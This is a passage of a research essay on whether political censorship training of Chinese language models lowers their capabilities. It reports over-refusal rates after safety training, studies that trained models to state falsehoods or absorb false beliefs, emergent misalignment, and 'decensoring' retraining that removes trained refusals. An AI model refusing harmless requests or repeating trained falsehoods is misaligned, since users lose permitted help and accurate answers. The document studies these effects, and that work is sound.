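Even in hacking, K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability. It gained 48 points over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33 percent. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two models as sharing the same base and differing mainly in post-training. If so, Moonshot withheld some practice in hacking but didn't erase what the base model had already read about it. The remaining gain probably came from better general programming and reasoning, which a filter for attack material wouldn't remove.

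The political equivalent would be to remove every account of the Tiananmen killings from the training text. The model would not know about the event, and editing its refusals could not restore the facts, but there is no reason to expect its algebra to get worse. The edited Qwen models discussed forbidden subjects without being taught new facts, so Alibaba evidently had not removed such material thoroughly.

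### What this predicts for political training

On this evidence, political training by a large developer should reduce a model's capabilities less than ordinary safety training does. Safety training seems to lower benchmark scores by a few points or less when the developer mixes in enough reasoning problems. Political examples are only part of the material a Chinese company uses to make a model safe, and their subjects are further from those of the usual benchmarks. Learning to refuse questions about explosives or hacking might make a model too cautious about ordinary chemistry or programming, whereas learning to avoid Tiananmen is more likely to make it too cautious about history.

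The training may not need many examples either. Xie and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 38.3 to 89.3 percent with ten examples from DirectRefusal, and to 98.2 percent with ten from STAR-1. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to make a small Qwen model avoid nearly all questions about Taiwan.

It is harder to teach a model to refuse only the questions it should. After training on ten harmful examples from R1-ACT, the model answered 43.8 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. With the full 959 examples, which included harmless requests, it answered 81.2 percent. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 percent of such questions before any safety training, 48 percent after safety training without harmless requests, and 22 percent after training that included them.

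Chinese developers have the same problem, because the national standard limits how many permitted questions a model may refuse. Meeting that limit probably takes thousands of training examples, but many would be ordinary, helpful answers about Chinese history and government, which are less likely to teach the model to refuse everything.

The greatest risk to capability comes from the form of the political answers. R1's censored replies have an empty reasoning trace followed by a stock statement, so they closely resemble DirectRefusal. A small company that downloaded a foreign reasoning model and fine-tuned it only on a thousand such replies would be repeating the *Safety Tax* experiment and should expect a large loss. The method would cause that loss, so a thousand equally short replies about gardening might do similar damage.

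### Where the comparison may fail

Almost all of these experiments trained models to refuse or to give better answers. Political training also teaches them to give false answers. With the UltraFeedback training, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, instead rose from 56.37 to 61.05 as λ increased from 0 to 2. Its arithmetic got worse over the same range, so a model can lose capability without learning falsehoods, but this doesn't show whether learning them would add to the loss.

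Training a model to make false statements may reduce its capability more than training it to refuse, because a false statement contradicts what the model has learned and a refusal does not. Suppose a model is trained to say that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989. Its training data also covers the families of the dead, the foreign reports and the annual vigils in Hong Kong. The developer can leave those facts in place, so that the model contradicts itself, or train it to deny them too, which takes more examples and changes more of what it has learned.

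Rewarding a reasoning model for answers that contradict its reasoning may also teach it that answers don't have to follow from reasoning, which would be damaging in mathematics. SAVeR² includes a reward for reasoning and answers that agree on whether a request is safe. When Sun and colleagues removed that reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 33.73 to 30.13. But that is a difference of six problems, and removing a reward for consistency is a much milder change than rewarding inconsistency.

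The direct evidence is limited. OpenAI's experiments with wrong advice showed that training a model on falsehoods in one field can affect its behaviour in others (emergent misalignment), so political conformity training could also have wider effects. But the Taiwan answers that Naseh and colleagues used included both party-line statements and evasions, and they had little effect on the model's mathematics and science scores. However, there were only thirty of these answers among a thousand reasoning examples, and all of them were about one subject.

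R1 may have avoided most of this problem by not reasoning about the questions it censors. That makes experiments on refusals a fairly good guide to R1. They are a worse guide to the recent Chinese models that seldom refuse and instead argue for the official position, because those models have to produce reasoning that leads to that position.

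## Whether the comparisons made so far could detect a cost

The main evidence that political training does not measurably reduce capability is that decensored models score about as well as the originals. This rules out a large loss of general knowledge or routine mathematical skill only if decensoring reversed the training's side effects along with the censorship, which nobody has shown. Most of the tests are also too small to reveal a loss of a few points, and they barely cover the subjects where a loss is most likely.

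### What equal scores imply

The argument from decensored models has three steps:

1. Suppose that political training made the model less capable.
2. Decensoring reverses that training, including the damage.
3. The decensored copy should then score higher than the original.

The decensored copies of R1 did not score clearly higher than the original. This would suggest that conformity training had not made R1 less capable only if decensoring reverses such damage. Perplexity and Microsoft trained R1 further on new answers rather than returning it to an earlier state, and there is no obvious reason why training it to discuss Tiananmen would repair a weakness in algebra.

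The toy model with two weights shows how the damage could remain after retraining. One step of safety training changed its weights by (−0.02, 0.1). The first change lowered its reasoning score by 0.02, and the second made it more compliant. Retraining that reversed both changes would restore the score. But retraining that changed the weights by (0, −0.1) would also remove all the added compliance, while leaving the reasoning score 0.02 too low.

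Decensoring does not always erase even the political training. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter decensored model refused political topics again when they ran it with its weights rounded to 8-bit numbers.

Let c be the loss from political training, r the share of that loss that decensoring repairs, d the damage from the new training, and g any skill that the new examples add. Then

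change in score = rc − d + g

Suppose R1 would have scored 92 percent on some test without political training and scores 90 with it, so c = 2. Suppose also that decensoring recovers half of the loss, or 1 point, while the retraining lowers the score by 1.5 points and the reasoning traces in the new examples raise it by 0.5. The net change is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the decensored copy also scores 90, and comparing it with R1 would not reveal the two-point loss.

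Such a cancellation is unlikely in two separately trained copies, but the scores can be equal without any coincidence if r is zero. Gentle retraining that doesn't repair, damage or add anything will always leave the score at 90, however large c is.

The added skill, g, can also hide damage from the retraining, which makes the whole procedure look harmless. It may have nothing to do with what the examples teach. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo, an American open model. A retrained Qwen could therefore improve at mathematics for reasons unrelated to politics.

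### How small a difference the tests can show

Even if decensoring repaired everything, a test needs enough questions to show the improvement. A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error from this source as

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 88.5 percent on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, that is √(0.885 × 0.115 / 14,042) = 0.0027, or about 0.3 points.

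The table applies the formula to DeepSeek's distilled Llama, the model in Perplexity's more detailed comparison. Its last two columns give the smallest difference between two models that would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. All figures except the number of questions are percentages or percentage points:

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | Smallest clear difference, scores treated as independent | Smallest clear difference, compared question by question |
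|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 88.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 94.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 65.2 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 70.0 | 8.4 | 23 | 16 |

(The full R1 scores higher on AIME, which brings its standard error down to 7.3.)

Question-by-question comparison is more sensitive because both models take the same test. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. The last column uses this rule of thumb because calculating the exact figure requires knowing which questions each model got right, and Perplexity's model card gives only the totals.

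Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models with a series of random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 41.7 to 61.7 percent when only the seed changed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, with the largest on AIME and another small contest. The distilled Llama in the table also varied widely in accuracy on AIME 2025 over repeated runs in Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

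Testers can remove most of this variation by averaging many attempts. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averages of 32 attempts per problem had a standard deviation of only about one point on AIME. Averaging can't make up for having just 30 problems, though, because another 30 of similar difficulty might suit one model better.

Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the scores are treated as independent, two models must differ by 11 points to be clearly different. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and using both methods reduces it to between 2 and 4.

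A difference that would just pass the significance test is still easy to miss, because chance will push the measured value below the threshold about half the time. Miller therefore calculates how large a true difference must be for a test to detect it 80 percent of the time. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, it must be 13.2 points if each model answers once and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. A three-point difference takes about 969 questions. (These figures use a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models. Miller's stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the 969 to about 730.)

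Those numbers assume that the two models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of only 0.5. The correlation between a decensored copy and its original should be much higher. If it were 0.95, the same formula would require only about 650 questions to detect a one-point difference, provided that the testers averaged enough attempts at each question. A careful comparison of R1 with its copies could therefore have been far more sensitive than the published ones.

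Some published error bars are also too narrow. DROP, one of the tests Perplexity used, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this with Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small, so an error bar in the middle of that range should be twice as wide.

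### What the published results exclude

For Perplexity's distilled pair, the rule of thumb gives these rough 95 percent ranges for the true change after decensoring:

| Test | Measured change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.12 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.3 | −1.7 to +2.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.15 | −6.8 to +6.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | −16 to +16 |

The ranges assume one attempt per question. Averaging several attempts would narrow them, especially for AIME, but only the MMLU range excludes a gain of one point. Multiverse Computing's edited 80-billion-parameter Qwen gained 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. A one-point gain can't be excluded there either, because the range runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.1.

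A limit on the gain is not yet a limit on the cost. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

c = (change in score + d − g) / r

If decensoring repaired all the damage, caused no new damage and added no skill, political training lowered the distilled Llama's MMLU score by at most 0.4 points. If decensoring repaired half the damage and caused one point of new damage, the limit rises to (0.4 + 1) / 0.5 = 2.8 points. If it repaired a tenth and caused no new damage, the limit is 4 points, and if it repaired none, there is no limit.

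If conformity training had weakened every ability, decensoring should raise scores consistently across many tests. MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's decensored version of R1, did better than R1 on ten of the 14 tests where Microsoft found a difference. If each test were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18 percent of the time. The result is consistent with no gain or a small one, but not easily with a broad gain of several points.

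The Huawei and China Unicom experiments, which made models more compliant, don't depend on r because both teams could test the model before they trained it. But only part of the training they added was political.

### What the usual tests leave out

Political training is most likely to affect history, law, social science and long analytical writing in Chinese. MMLU covers some of these subjects, but companies usually report only the overall score. MMLU's 57 subjects average about 246 questions each, so a 20-point drop in one subject would mean about 49 more wrong answers. That would lower the overall score by about 0.35 points, which is too little to notice even in a question-by-question comparison.

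The scores published for R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1 and the edited Qwen models include no separate results for history, law or long analysis in Chinese. Microsoft measured whether its model's answers on blocked topics addressed the question, but not whether they were correct. Nous Research did check the facts in answers on sensitive subjects, but it asked about those subjects directly, so its results can't show whether a model makes mistakes when a censored fact matters to a question about something else.

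False beliefs can spread to other questions in this way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as established facts. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It then used the false law to solve physics problems, although it could recognise the claim as wrong when asked to criticise a text that made it. When Qwen3-32B was trained on a set of such claims, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference.

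An algebra test would not detect the error in the model that had learned the false law of gravity. One could test for a political equivalent of that error by asking why China's birth rate fell so sharply around 1960, without mentioning the Great Leap Forward or the famine. A model trained to play down the famine might look for another explanation. A benchmark of such questions could reveal a loss of capability that mathematics tests and direct questions about the famine would miss.

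Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, could be affected more. If an agent has to sort 50 documents from a news archive and has a 2 percent chance of refusing or going off course at each one, it will finish the whole job only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, of the time. R1 is willing to summarise and translate censored articles, which suggests that the real risk per document may be lower, at least for simple processing. To measure that risk, researchers would have to put sensitive material into otherwise ordinary tasks and compare how often a censored model and its decensored copy complete them. Multiverse's decensored GLM 5.1 has a published score for command-line tasks, but that score is weak evidence about work of this kind.

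### An experiment that would settle the question

A developer could avoid the uncertainty about decensoring by never having to decensor anything. It would take one pretrained model and put it through the same post-training three times:

| Version | Added to the ordinary post-training examples |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Political | Refusals and party-line answers on political subjects |
| Neutral | The same number of refusals, of the same length, on a harmless subject such as gardening |

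The difference in ability between the plain and political versions would be the cost defined at the start, Δ. The neutral version would help identify its cause. If the political and neutral versions lost the same amount of ability, the cause would be training on refusals, whatever their subject. If only the political version lost ability, the cause would be the political content. Since training on party-line answers also teaches the model falsehoods, the neutral examples should include as many false statements about gardening.

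Outsiders can't get the same comparison from the raw and finished versions of released models, because the two differ by all of post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adjusted the raw Qwen2.5 model so that its internal activity matched the finished model's on harmless text. The two still diverged sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. Since any part of post-training could have caused this difference, the paper does not conclude that Alibaba introduced it deliberately.

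The developer would also have to train each version several times with different seeds. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the public training recipe from which Microsoft took its safety examples, reports fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama three times on the same data with different seeds. The three runs had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, so a two-point gap between one political run and one plain run could easily be luck. With that much variation, the developer would need about seven runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a two-point drop.

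This takes much less computing with smaller models. In *Tulu 3*, five runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. Each final run used 32 GPUs (the chips used to train models) for six hours, while the 70-billion-parameter model used 64 GPUs for 50 hours. Fifteen runs of the smaller model, five for each version, would use 2,880 GPU-hours, less than the 3,200 for one run of the larger model. These figures cover fine-tuning on examples but not reinforcement learning, and a result for a small model might not hold for one the size of R1.

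Before training, the developer should choose the tests and decide how small a difference counts as equal. Failing to find a significant difference proves very little, because a very small test will rarely find one. An equivalence test requires the whole plausible range of the difference to lie within the chosen limits. With limits of one point either way, Perplexity's MMLU result would pass, and its results on MATH-500, GPQA and AIME would fail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence limits fixed in advance and a null test, which checks for faults in the method by confirming that it reports no difference between two samples from the same model.

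The developer could then decensor the political version using Perplexity's method and test it again. Because the true loss of capability would already be known, the second test would measure r, which researchers could use to reinterpret the results for R1.

### The closest experiments so far

*Tulu 3* includes part of this design, with safety examples in place of political ones. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on its full set of examples and again without the safety examples. Leaving them out raised the score from 31.5 to 32.6 on MATH and from 76.2 to 76.9 on GSM8K, but lowered it from 86.2 to 84.5 on HumanEval. The average across the 11 non-safety tests was 57.1 with the safety examples and 56.5 without them. This is good evidence that training a model on safety refusals can do almost no harm to its other abilities when the refusals are mixed into a large and varied set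 of examples, although the team reported only one run without them.

Most experiments that train models towards a political position measure only the position. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that as few as 100 slanted examples could shift a model's views on subjects the examples did not cover. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models to lean right and also checked their "utility", meaning whether their answers were grammatical and relevant. A model could have become much worse at mathematics without affecting that result. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) fine-tuned models on neutral text as a control, as well as on political text, but measured their political positions and not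 their abilities.

One older sign of a cost comes from 2023 research by Feng and colleagues, cited in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). In that research, training on partisan text made models worse at detecting misinformation. That task depends on political judgement, so the result fits a cost confined to politically related tasks better than a general one.

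Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, may have come closest to the full experiment. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Anthropic's Claude answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. They then fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The slanted copies moved in the expected direction on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and even on everyday matters such as holiday plans. The balanced copy also moved somewhat to the right of the original, which shows why a control is necessary.

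Every politically trained copy stayed within one point of the original on GSM8K, an arithmetic test. For a model that solves 95 percent of the test's 1,319 problems, a difference smaller than about 1.2 points could be due to chance, so the result rules out a large loss but not a small one. GSM8K was the only general capability test, and its problems are easy for a model as strong as GPT-4.1. The copies were also trained on defensible opinions, whereas Chinese developers train their models to refuse questions and to repeat false official accounts.

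Graham and colleagues did test falsehoods on another subject, food safety, with a very different result. They fine-tuned three more copies of GPT-4.1 on 100 questions. One copy learned accurate answers, another learned accurate answers in the style of a wellness magazine, and the third learned pseudoscience. The pseudoscience copy lost 16.2 points on GSM8K, while the other two stayed within a point of the original model. Since all three copies were trained on the same questions, and the wellness-style answers were similar in tone to the pseudoscience, the false content is the most likely cause of the drop.

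This is the best evidence that political falsehoods could harm unrelated skills, but the comparison has limits. Pseudoscience involves rejecting evidence and careful reasoning in general, so training on it might affect arithmetic more than training on a false account of one historical event would. The copy also trained only on false answers, while a large developer would mix them with hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples. Researchers could test the political case with three similar sets of answers about modern Chinese history: one accurate, one accurate but in official language, and one false.
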